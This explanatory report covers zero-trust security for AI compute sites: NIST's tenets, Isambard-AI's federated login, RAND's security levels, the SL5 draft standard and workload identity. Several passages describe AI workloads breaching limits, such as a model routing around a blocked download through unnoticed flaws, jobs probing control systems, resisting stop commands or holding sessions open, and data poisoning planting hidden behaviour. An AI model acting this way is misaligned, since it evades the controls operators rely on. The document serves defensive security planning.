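# Zero-Trust Security for AI Infrastructure and Development Environments

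## What zero trust means and what an AI site has to protect

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every request for access, instead of trusting a person, machine or program because of its location on a network. Each check covers who or what is asking, the state of the machine the request comes from, and what the organisation's policy allows. Zero trust began in corporate and government networks, and organisations now apply it to the computing clusters that train and run AI models.

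In the older design, perimeter security, an organisation puts a firewall between its network and the internet, requires people to log in at the edge, and trusts nearly everything inside. This works tolerably well against attackers who stay outside, but it fails once someone gets in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that one login gives access to many resources and nothing stops the intruder from moving from machine to machine, which security specialists call lateral movement.

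Suppose a company has 500 staff accounts and 60 internal services, and every service accepts any caller on the company network. An attacker who steals any one of the 500 passwords can reach all 60 services. Suppose instead that each account opens only the five services its owner uses, and that only four accounts can reach the store of AI models. The same theft then exposes five services, and an attacker who wants the models needs one of those four accounts. The attacker will look for them, as Rose and colleagues expect.

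Before the term "zero trust" existed, the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had a plan to secure individual transactions instead of the perimeter, and a group called the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterization" in 2004. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined "zero trust" in 2010. In 2014 Google published a paper on its internal system, BeyondCorp, which *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes as the start of a push that lasted nearly a decade. A 2021 executive order told US federal agencies to adopt the approach. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had still not fully addressed the federal guidance in their plans by August 2026. Several, including the Departments of Energy and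 Education, had not finished identifying the actors on their own systems, which they need to do before they can apply an access policy to those actors' requests.

### The definition and the tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its present task needs. The definition comes with seven tenets, which in plain words are these:

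1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, including traffic that never leaves the building.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, and logging in to one thing opens nothing else.
4. The decision depends on current facts, such as the requester's identity, the software on the machine, the time of day and recent behaviour.
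5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its machines and presumes none of them sound.
6. Checks come before access and continue during it, so a user may have to prove identity again halfway through.
7. The organisation records as much as it can about machines, traffic and requests, and uses the records to improve its policy.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security for some time. The wording is also somewhat loose. The definition concerns each request, while the third tenet concerns each session and allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for a person reading a few files, but it matters a good deal for a program that can make thousands of requests in one session.

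### One request, from laptop to login

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues split the decision point further, into a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out by sending the enforcement point instructions to open or close the connection. These instructions travel on a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries the data.

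Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer designed around 5,448 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), is a real example. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC Digital* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher logs in. A small program on the researcher's laptop sends a cryptographic key to be signed and opens the login page of an identity broker, which runs in a public cloud separate from the supercomputer. The broker sends the researcher to their own university to prove their identity, then checks with a project portal whether they belong to a current project and under which accounts. If both checks pass, a certificate authority signs the key and the laptop receives a short-lived certificate that names those accounts. The researcher uses the certificate to connect to one of the supercomputer's login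 nodes through a bastion, a stripped-down machine that only relays connections.

In NIST's terms, the broker, the portal and the certificate authority together act as the decision point, and the bastion and login node enforce its decisions. If the researcher's university affiliation or project ends, the researcher can't get a new certificate.

Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the last enforcement point the implicit trust zone. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where everyone has cleared security and is considered safe. A checkpoint can't control what happens past it, so the remedy is to move checkpoints closer to whatever needs protecting and keep the zone small. Supercomputer designers, however, usually trust the whole inner network because checks slow it down, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that encryption is still uncommon on these machines' fast networks and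 shared file systems. The largest implicit trust zone at an AI site therefore tends to be the one that contains the models.

### The seven pillars of the US defence model

NIST's document describes principles and components, while the Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) sorts the practical work into seven pillars. The user pillar covers continuously authenticating people and controlling what they may do. The device pillar covers using each machine's health and patching to help decide whether to grant its requests. Applications and workload covers all software, including the containers and virtual machines that run it. The data pillar covers labelling data, encrypting it and tracking where it goes. Network and environment covers dividing the network into parts and controlling what passes between them. Automation and orchestration covers automatic responses to problems, such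 as blocking an action. Visibility and analytics covers collecting records of events and behaviour and searching them for signs of attack.

Decision and enforcement points belong to the automation pillar. *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), has organisations collect and document their access rules before setting up decision points. This order is sensible because a policy engine needs a written policy to apply. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the whole programme into 152 activities across five phases, with 91 of the activities for the basic "target" level. The primer suits office-style IT best, and NSA leaves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, to possible later editions.

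### The parts of an AI site

An AI site has some parts that an office lacks, and they are easiest to understand in the order a computing job reaches them.

Users connect through the login service and submit jobs to a scheduler, which keeps the queue and decides which machines run each job. Isambard-AI uses a common scheduler called Slurm. The jobs run on GPU nodes, which are servers that each hold several of these expensive processors. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and a fast network joins the nodes because the GPUs must exchange partial results at every step. Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved at intervals in case something breaks.

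A finished model goes into a model registry, a catalogue of versions from which other systems fetch what they need. Inference servers load models from the registry and use them to answer users' questions, so they are the part of the site most exposed to the outside world. Staff, and increasingly AI agents, write and test code on development machines. These machines use a package mirror, an internal copy of public software packages, so they don't have to download packages from the internet. Administrators work through a management network. At Isambard-AI, this is a separate network for about 20 people, who log in with hardware keys, and none of them can administer every service.

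Much of what the site has to protect exists in several of these places at once. Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are the clearest example. They sit in storage as checkpoints, in the registry as finished files, and in the memory of GPU nodes and inference servers while in use. Anyone who has them can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which makes them somewhat awkward to steal. Training methods are easier to take, because a model's design, its mix of data and the settings that made the run succeed may fit in a short document or in somebody's head.

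Data needs protection against both theft and tampering. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) cites research in which a fairly small number of poisoned training samples could, under particular conditions, plant a hidden behaviour in a model. It adds that nobody can establish a model's integrity by examining its code. Computing time also needs protection, because thieves can resell it or use it to run a stolen model.

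The last item on the list is the ability to stop a job, which is easy to forget because it is not a file. Isambard-AI has kill switches that people outside its team can operate. These switches can cut off one user or, in an extreme case, shut the bastions and lock everyone out. But a job that the scheduler has already started normally keeps running after its owner's connection drops, so stopping it takes a separate command that must get through even when something has gone wrong inside the cluster.

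NIST's document offers little help with protecting these assets. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* points out that the NIST document mentions neither model files nor the origin of training data.

### Outsiders, insiders and the workload itself

An outsider starts with no legitimate access and usually gets in by stealing credentials, exploiting an internet-facing server, or planting something harmful in a package or model file that the site will download. Outsiders range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade protection by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

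Insiders are employees, contractors and partners who already have access and misuse it. Zero trust limits what they can reach but doesn't detect their intent. Rose and colleagues note that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to open the employee database. Similarly, an engineer whose job includes copying checkpoints can also copy them for an improper purpose. Monitoring may flag copying at an unusual volume or hour.

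The third adversary is a workload, a program or job running on the cluster, that acts against the limits its operators have set. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* sorts adversaries into external attackers, insiders, supply-chain adversaries and nation-states, all of which are people or organisations. Most security thinking also treats people as the threat. It assumes that approved software does what its authors intended, and that the danger comes from unapproved software or from approved software that someone has altered. Security checks are based on this assumption. In NIST's design, a monitoring system reports to the policy engine whether a machine is patched, whether its approved components are intact and whether it has any unapproved components.

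An AI model can pass all of these checks and still do something nobody approved. Its file matches the one the site signed, and its credentials are genuine. But its behaviour comes from training, not from code a programmer wrote line by line, and it varies with the task and whatever text the model has just read. A valid signature proves only that the weights have not changed since somebody signed them.

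A model can breach a site's security without malice. If training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may respond to a blocked download by trying another route, perhaps through a flaw that the site's staff had missed. A model at OpenAI found and used weaknesses of this sort in July 2026. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) discussed a related risk in software agents that help to run a network, warning that an attacker might trick such an agent or steal its credentials. Both remain real dangers, but they involve a human attacker, and the third adversary, the model itself, may act without one.

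Organisations often give a trusted employee somewhat more access than the job requires, relying on conscience, a contract and the fear of dismissal to prevent misuse. The threat of dismissal does not restrain a program, which can also run as many copies at once, faster than anyone can follow. *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes a warning from Google's engineers that attackers can use the speed of AI to compromise privileged credentials. The engineers' proposed successor to BeyondCorp checks each action, by people and agents alike, instead of checking access to the application as a whole. A site that takes the third adversary seriously has to go a little further when it sets permissions, and assume that a workload will eventually use every permission it holds and every flaw it can reach.

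### Does zero trust only move the trust somewhere else?

Critics often object that zero trust only moves trust from the network to the identity provider, which verifies who is making a request, and the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. An attacker who controls both can reach everything they protect.

Rose and colleagues concede much of this. In their design, no two resources communicate without approval, so an administrator who can edit the rules can make unapproved changes, and a compromised policy administrator component can grant access that the policy would have denied. If the decision point goes offline, work may stop across the organisation. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that DISA regards identity management as "the critical first layer" of the Pentagon's zero-trust architecture.

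A recent case seems to support the critics. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported a breach that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. The Air Force had built Cloud One on a zero-trust architecture. A source cited by Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust deadline*, said that the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which is the part the critics' objection concerns. The Pentagon has not confirmed the attack, so the details may change. Kindervag, speaking to Bernstein about failures in general, said that when a self-described zero-trust system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". This is too convenient as a defence of zero trust, because no breach could then count against the design. A flaw in the control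 plane's software also differs from a badly written rule and needs a different repair.

A better reply is that the perimeter design also depended on a login system, and anyone who gained control of the directory of accounts controlled the network. It depended on every machine inside the perimeter as well. Zero trust still depends on the login system but removes much of the dependence on those machines. In the invented company above, security now depends on a handful of components rather than on the weakest of 60 services. A small team can patch and watch that few components closely, with a log of every change to their settings.

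A site can also divide trust among separate systems. According to Alam and colleagues, researchers at Isambard-AI prove their identity through their universities, while administrators use a separate identity provider. The management network accepts no connections from other zones, so someone who steals a researcher's login cannot use it to rewrite the policy. Even an administrator's account gives access to only some of the services.

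The objection still has force, since the few components that remain are worth more to an attacker than any single server used to be. An attacker who can read the access rules in the tool that stores them can also learn which accounts to steal. At an AI site, some of the site's own jobs may also probe whatever they can reach. Those jobs have to contact an enforcement point to get any work done, but they don't need to reach the policy engine behind it, so the network should give them no route there.

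## Choosing a protection level and an order of work

An organisation has to decide which attackers each asset should withstand. If it gives a policy engine, a folder of unreleased models and a public web page the same protection, it will probably overspend on the page and underspend on the models. It then has to put the work in order, because many security measures depend on others.

### RAND's five levels

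The usual scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal a model. Each security level (SL) is meant to counter one of five grades of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Zero-trust stage |
|---|---|---|---|
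| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege | Traditional |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, outside security reviews | Initial |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Far fewer people with access to weights, two independent security layers | Advanced |
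| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, four layers | Optimal |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers | Optimal, carried over from SL4 |

The last column refers to a four-stage maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for grading an organisation's zero-trust work. The top stage already appears at SL4, so a site can finish its zero-trust programme and still lack the isolation that RAND considers necessary against the strongest attackers.

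RAND also claims less for SL5, the highest level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most of their operations.

The scale covers only the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a parallel scale of five insight security levels for training methods and design know-how. That scale relies mainly on compartments, which keep any one person or system from holding the complete method.

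An organisation has to judge for itself which level it needs on either scale, based on who would want the asset, what they could do with it, and whether the owner could undo the loss. For example, a company can cut off a thief who is using its GPUs once it notices, but it can't take back stolen weights.

An asset's protection level also applies to everything that can reach it. If a model needs SL3, so does every server that loads it and every account that can read it. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system.

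The levels are based on the capabilities of human attackers, so an AI workload that exceeds its limits doesn't clearly fit any of them. SL3 seems the right minimum for anything such a workload can access. It is the first level to cover insiders, and RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that an attacker may know of unpublished flaws or have studied the system longer than its developers did. A capable model with network access could fit that description within a few hours.

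### The SL5 Standard and the Weight Enclave

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level into written requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

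This preliminary first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The SL5 draft contains 43 controls in ten families, written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the original control and adds to it. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The SL5 draft steers that choice towards operations on protected models and their encryption keys. If the operation involves weights, one of the two approvers must hold the highest internal clearance. A company that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, because later versions will add most of the controls in existing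 high-security government baselines.

The design centres on the Weight Enclave, an isolated zone for every system that needs direct access to a protected model. It sits inside a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world. Training, inference and research on the model's internals happen in the enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Nobody can write and try out code there interactively. Experiments that AI models devise run in confined environments on the larger network, outside the enclave.

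Each enclave occupies one building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. A hardware cap on outbound traffic makes sending the weights out impractically slow, and anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted disks.

Much of the rest would be new to a technology company, though not to an intelligence agency:

- Rooms follow the US rules for handling intelligence secrets, which generally means no windows and no wireless devices. Racks that process protected models must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power.
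- Two people with the top clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Vetting starts with a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances.
- Chip makers must build in memory isolation, tamper protection and a hardware identity. Buyers have to ask for these before the chip's design is final.
- All outside data waits in a physically separate staging area for screening, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that present screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attack.

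Unlike in government practice, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, which makes the standard weaker. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider but leave measures aimed specifically at it to later versions of the standard.

### What AI companies have promised

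Google has tied a public commitment to RAND's scale. It published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the new version raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. SL3 is defined by roughly the same attackers, so the label may understate the aim, but Google has not necessarily adopted all of SL3's measures.

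Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own safety roadmap from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has cited RAND's doubts about stopping state attackers as a reason for not promising to implement the highest protections on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and set more detailed goals for them. This is some progress, but outsiders can't use it to determine Anthropic's security level.

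The SL5 Standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. According to the draft, being listed there doesn't imply endorsement. It also doesn't commit either company to SL5.

Much less is public about the levels companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, the task force's lead said that no company publishes its level and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires weights to be kept only on servers, so a company with weights on laptops would not meet even SL2. Until companies let outsiders assess them and publish the results, a stated level is best read as a target.

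### NSA's phases as an order of work

RAND's levels define a security goal but include little guidance on how to reach it. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) begins a series that divides the 91 target-level activities into three phases, with 14 in Discovery, 36 in Phase One and 41 in Phase Two. The phases support 13, 30 and 34 capabilities respectively, which add up to more than the 42 target-level capabilities because some span several phases. NSA may write guidelines for the two advanced phases later.

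During discovery, the organisation inventories its users, devices, applications and data. The user inventory lists ordinary and privileged accounts, including those that individual applications manage themselves, and NSA includes programs as well as people. The device inventory records each machine's owner and health. The application inventory lists what runs, and the data catalogue lists the data those applications handle. The organisation also maps its data flows, drafts its first access rules, and identifies the points where it could detect or block outgoing data.

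Phase One then builds on these lists by adding basic measures, such as organisation-wide multifactor login, a policy of denying users access by default, and tools for labelling data. Phase Two starts to connect these measures, for instance through access rules that respond to changing circumstances.

An organisation that skips Discovery usually learns what its inventory is missing when it starts denying access by default. Suppose the inventory omits the account that saves checkpoints every night. The new rule blocks that account, and a training run that has been going for three weeks can no longer save its progress. Under pressure, an administrator adds an exception for the whole cluster, which may well remain. An inventory can also fail by listing accounts that should have been removed. In an NSA scenario, an attacker tries a password stolen from a contractor who recently left, and the system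 refuses it because the account is no longer approved in the inventory. Without the inventory, the login would probably have looked normal.

Gaps in the data catalogue are harder to notice. A tool that detects sensitive files leaving the network relies on the catalogue to identify them, so it will miss a checkpoint that a researcher copied to a scratch folder under another name.

NSA doesn't intend the phases as a strict sequence. For example, its guideline suggests finishing three Phase One activities before the activity on controlling the use of data, which belongs to the earlier Discovery phase. The dependencies between activities therefore matter more than the phase labels. The lists also go out of date, so NSA's scenario has the organisation review its accounts every month. A cluster that starts thousands of jobs a day would have to record types of job and their owners, and leave individual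 jobs to the scheduler's log.

### NIST's profile and overlays for AI

Two NIST projects complement these documents. The Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The control overlays, proposed in a concept paper in August 2025, adapt SP 800-53 to particular uses, including generative AI, AI agents and the work of AI developers.

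NIST's profile helps an organisation state the results it wants, and its overlays help the organisation pick controls. The SL5 Standard builds on the same catalogue as the overlays, so a control number means the same thing in both. An organisation using the profile or the overlays still has to answer RAND's question about which attacker to plan for. NIST first released both as drafts for comment, so a laboratory should check which version is in force before writing either into a contract.

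### A laboratory with 2,000 GPUs

A hypothetical laboratory has 120 staff and 250 servers with eight GPUs each, or 2,000 GPUs in total. Its best model has 400 billion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model is less capable than the world's leading models, but it writes software well enough that a criminal group would want to steal it. The laboratory uses 200 of the servers for training and 30 to answer customers' questions. The other 20 run code written by AI agents and hold no copy of the model.

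| Asset | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model, in every copy | SL3 | Criminals and insiders could use or sell them |
| The 230 servers that load them | SL3 | A thief needs only one |
| Login service, policy engine, signing keys | SL3 | Whoever controls them can open the rest |
| Scheduler and stop command | SL3 | A misbehaving job might try to disable them |
| Training methods | Insight level 3 | A departing employee can carry them out by memory |
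| Training data | SL2 to read, SL3 to change | Most of it is public, but tampering would affect the model |
| The 20 servers for agents' code | SL2 from outside, SL3 from inside | They hold little to steal, but the code may try to get out |
| Staff laptops | SL2 | They hold no weights |
| Models already published | SL1 | They contain no secret |

The laboratory here extends RAND's scale to cover tampering and escape as well as theft. Applying SL3 selectively saves little on the cluster, where 230 of 250 servers need it anyway. The savings come from the laptops and from the many staff who never need to handle the weights.

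The organisation decides against SL4 for now because RAND advises bringing one level to maturity before paying for the next, and SL4 would require four independent security layers and source-code audits of hardware. The decision should change if the next model can do something that a foreign intelligence service would badly want.

A month of Discovery turns up 23 copies of the weights and 46 accounts that can read at least one of them. Six of the accounts belong to people who have left. The laboratory then chooses its first ten measures:

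1. Finish the inventory and give every item an owner, because the other measures draw on it.
2. Delete 19 of the 23 copies. This costs almost nothing and leaves four to guard.
3. Cut the accounts that can read the weights from 46 to 12, starting with the six leavers. Most staff only need to send the model questions, and a narrow interface lets them do that.
4. Give hardware security keys to those account holders and to all administrators, so that a stolen password isn't enough.
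5. Set up an internal package mirror, then stop the servers from opening connections to the internet. In the reverse order, work would halt on the first morning.
6. Replace jobs' permanent passwords with workload identities that expire when the job ends. A credential left behind in a script then becomes useless.
7. Require two people to approve any export of weights and any change to the access policy, which limits what one insider can do.
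8. Send logs to a separate system that neither jobs nor cluster administrators can alter, since an intruder will want to erase them.
9. Rehearse stopping a job that resists, and pay outside testers to try to steal an 800-gigabyte dummy file. Both will expose mistakes in the first eight measures.
10. Write security features into the next GPU order. They may not help for two years, but nobody can add them to a finished chip.

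The first three steps give attackers less to attack, which RAND emphasizes at SL3, before the laboratory spends much money. The ninth has some outside support. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank the field's needs, and specifications for expert attack testing and incident playbooks ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells such testing.

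These ten measures are not enough to reach SL3. The laboratory would still need, among other things, an insider-threat programme, routine sweeps for hidden devices and a second independent security layer.

### Whether research could continue at SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3's measures would protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They argued most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

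Much of the dispute depends on how many researchers have to handle the weights directly. RAND believes that most uses don't require free access to them. Thiergart and colleagues share this belief, and their design keeps rapid experimentation outside the enclave. They also expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, which would reduce the commercial disadvantage of an isolated network.

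Stricter protection would slow some researchers more than others. People who study a model's internals need direct access to it, and they often work by trying something small, looking at the result and trying again. If testing and signing took a day for each step, a researcher who now runs 20 steps in an afternoon would need 20 days.

Training across several sites would suffer more. Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest carrying updates between buildings on disks once a day, but they accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. At ten seconds a step, a run completes 8,640 steps a day, and today's methods exchange results at every step.

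Training methods are harder to protect than weights. The top two levels described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could restrict remote work, travel and communication, which could slow research because researchers make progress largely by talking to one another. A laboratory might therefore find SL5 practical for its weights but the equivalent level too burdensome for its training methods.

Companies may not accept even a tolerable security burden unless prompted. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

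The SL5 draft does not measure how much its rules would slow research, and it invites evidence that might change them. A laboratory could gather some of this evidence without building a shielded room, by having one team work under the enclave's coding rules for three months and counting the experiments it finishes.

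## Controlling access by people, jobs and AI agents

Access control at an AI site starts when a person logs in and may end hours later when a program reads a file on another machine. Later checks depend on earlier ones, so an organisation usually sets them up in the order they run.

The login method should resist fake login pages. A hardware security key does this by signing a challenge tied to the site's address, so a signature given to a fake site doesn't work on the real one. The policy engine then checks the device. It might require a laptop that the organisation manages, with an encrypted disk and this month's security updates, and refuse a correct login from any other machine. The person's role then determines what they may do. A role is a named set of permissions, such as submitting training jobs for one project, and it should end when the project does. Roles tend to gain permissions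 over time, because adding one takes a minute and people rarely report having too many.

A successful login produces a credential that expires, and operators choose very different lifetimes. Isambard-AI's certificates last 12 hours. MLeRP's *SSH Credentials* gives 24 hours for an Australian research cluster. At Upsun, a cloud-hosting company, users connect through a proxy, which signs a certificate valid for two minutes for the last step of the connection. Such a short lifetime is practical because the signing is automatic, whereas people who had to log in every two minutes would soon look for a way to avoid it.

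Expiry alone does little to reduce standing privilege, which is access that remains in force when nobody is using it. If ten administrators hold full rights all week, an attacker has 1,680 hours of administrator access to exploit. If each administrator requests those rights only when needed, for three hours a week, the total falls to 30 hours. This helps less against an intruder who already controls an administrator's laptop and can wait for the next request. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reduced standing privileges among the changes to its research environments after the July incident, but gives no figures.

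Some actions need approval each time, even from people whose role covers them. Copying model weights is the obvious one.

### The case of Isambard-AI

The UK government funded Isambard-AI in 2023 because British researchers had few large AI computers. The machine had to be easy for academics across the country to use, and many knew GPUs only through commercial clouds. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) therefore lists single sign-on and federated login among the requirements. It also calls for protection against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage", since a national facility is a conspicuous target. The UK's AI Safety Institute was to use the machine too, so it also had to meet government security rules.

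Jobs had to run directly on the hardware at full speed, so the designers couldn't readily use virtual machines to separate users, as cloud providers do with their customers. They had to rely more heavily on controlling who got in and what each person could reach.

Federation means trusting another organisation to confirm who someone is. Isambard-AI does this through MyAccessID, a service from GÉANT, the collaboration of Europe's national research networks. MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, which links more than 80 federations of universities and research bodies. This spares the Bristol team from issuing passwords to everyone, but Alam and colleagues point out that eduGAIN lacks features to control how thoroughly its members vet people.

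The zero-trust part of the design partly offsets this weakness, because a university login alone doesn't give access to anything. An official called an allocator creates a project with a time limit and a computing budget, then invites a principal investigator to lead it. The investigator invites researchers, who can't invite anyone else. Someone with a genuine university account but no invitation can't register.

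An invited researcher logs in through their university and has a separate Unix account for each project. They prepare their code on a login node and submit it to Slurm as a job. They can instead use a browser to open a notebook, an interactive page for running code. The identity broker then issues a time-limited token, and a program on the login node checks it with the broker before starting a session on a compute node. At a September 2024 workshop, 45 trainees ran notebooks this way at the same time.

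Certificates also saved the staff the work of managing users' SSH keys, the long-lived keys people traditionally use to connect to remote machines. StackHPC, a research-computing company, explains that with web login alone, somebody would still have to install, rotate and revoke those keys. The company has since built on Bristol's certificate tools for other federated projects.

The 12-hour limit on certificates applies only to new connections, so an open session can outlast its certificate. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* bans sessions that continue after the user disconnects, and forbids any attempt to get around the time limit, "including by AI agents". Login nodes close a session after 24 hours without input. Someone who connected in a certificate's last minute and left the session idle could therefore stay connected for nearly 36 hours after proving their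 identity. A program that sent input every hour could stay connected until the staff noticed. The centre can punish a user who breaks the ban, but only a technical limit would stop an agent that ignored it.

Alam and colleagues report that the division into zones can confuse people, and they expect trouble scaling it as services and users increase. Tailscale, the private-network tool that carries administrators' connections, was unfamiliar in supercomputing and may need extra work to integrate. Companies and government bodies, including the AI Safety Institute, fall outside the university federation, so the centre runs an "identity provider of last resort" for their staff. That provider isn't linked to the employers' systems, so the centre presumably has to find out by other means when one of these users changes jobs.

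The team finished this work in less than six months, partly because it had few older systems to accommodate. A laboratory with ten years of scripts and exceptions would probably take longer. The 2024 account predates the centre's planned independent security assessment, so it is better evidence that the design is usable than that it withstands attack.

### Workload identity and the shared-credential problem

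A researcher's certificate covers the researcher's own connection. But a running job also has to fetch data, read models and save checkpoints, and the services that store them need a way to tell jobs apart. The usual shortcut is to put one password or token in a script or a development environment template and let every job use it.

Suppose 300 jobs share a token for the checkpoint store, and one of them starts copying files it doesn't need. The store's log lists all 300 under the same name, so staff can't tell which job is responsible. Revoking the token stops the copying but also cuts off the other 299 jobs. With weeks of training at stake, someone will probably argue for leaving the token in place during the investigation.

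Workload identity gives each job a credential of its own. The usual example is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for issuing cryptographic identities to programs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, suggest it for AI agents as well. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, works roughly like this:

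1. An administrator registers each kind of workload, along with properties that identify it, such as its user account and software image.
2. A small SPIRE program on each server proves the server's identity to a central service.
3. When a job requests an identity, the program looks up the job's process in the operating system and compares it with the registered properties.
4. If they match, the job receives a private key and a short-lived certificate with its name. The program keeps renewing the certificate while the job runs.

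The job needs no password to get its first credential, so no password can be left in a script. The method depends on the server's operating system, so a job that takes control of a server can impersonate other workloads registered there. This is one reason to also require attestation before releasing anything valuable. The registered properties must also be specific enough to tell jobs apart. If all 300 jobs match one entry, they will receive certificates with the same name, and the log will be no more useful than before. The identity should therefore include the scheduler's job number.

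Many services still accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, notes that these tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the caller also signs each request with a private key. A token copied from a log is then useless without the key, but a malicious program running inside the job could use both.

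### Two-person authorisation for weights

Separate identities help staff trace a theft of weights afterwards. Two-person authorisation is meant to prevent theft by ensuring that no one acting alone can read, copy or export the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways of enforcing the two-person rule. In an approval workflow, software releases the file only after two authorised people agree. This is easy to add, but an administrator who can change the software may be able to skip the rule. A site can instead split the key that decrypts the weights. In the simplest version, it generates a random number R the same length as the key K. One custodian gets R, the other gets K XOR R (the two numbers combined bit by bit), and the site deletes K. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key, and combining the parts restores it. No administrator can bypass this by changing a setting, but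 the machine that decrypts the weights holds the whole key during decryption, so it also needs protection.

The NIST control that the SL5 requirement builds on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns that waiting for a second person could be dangerous in some emergencies. A command to stop a job should therefore need only one person.

At least two leading laboratories say they use the method. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* includes two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, but the entry doesn't specify how many people must approve or which actions require approval.

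These statements don't show how well the laboratories can stop their own staff. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for ASL-3, a protection level the company defined. That version treated insiders as out of scope if they had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Two-party authorisation constrains these people, but Anthropic did not promise under that policy that it would be enough.

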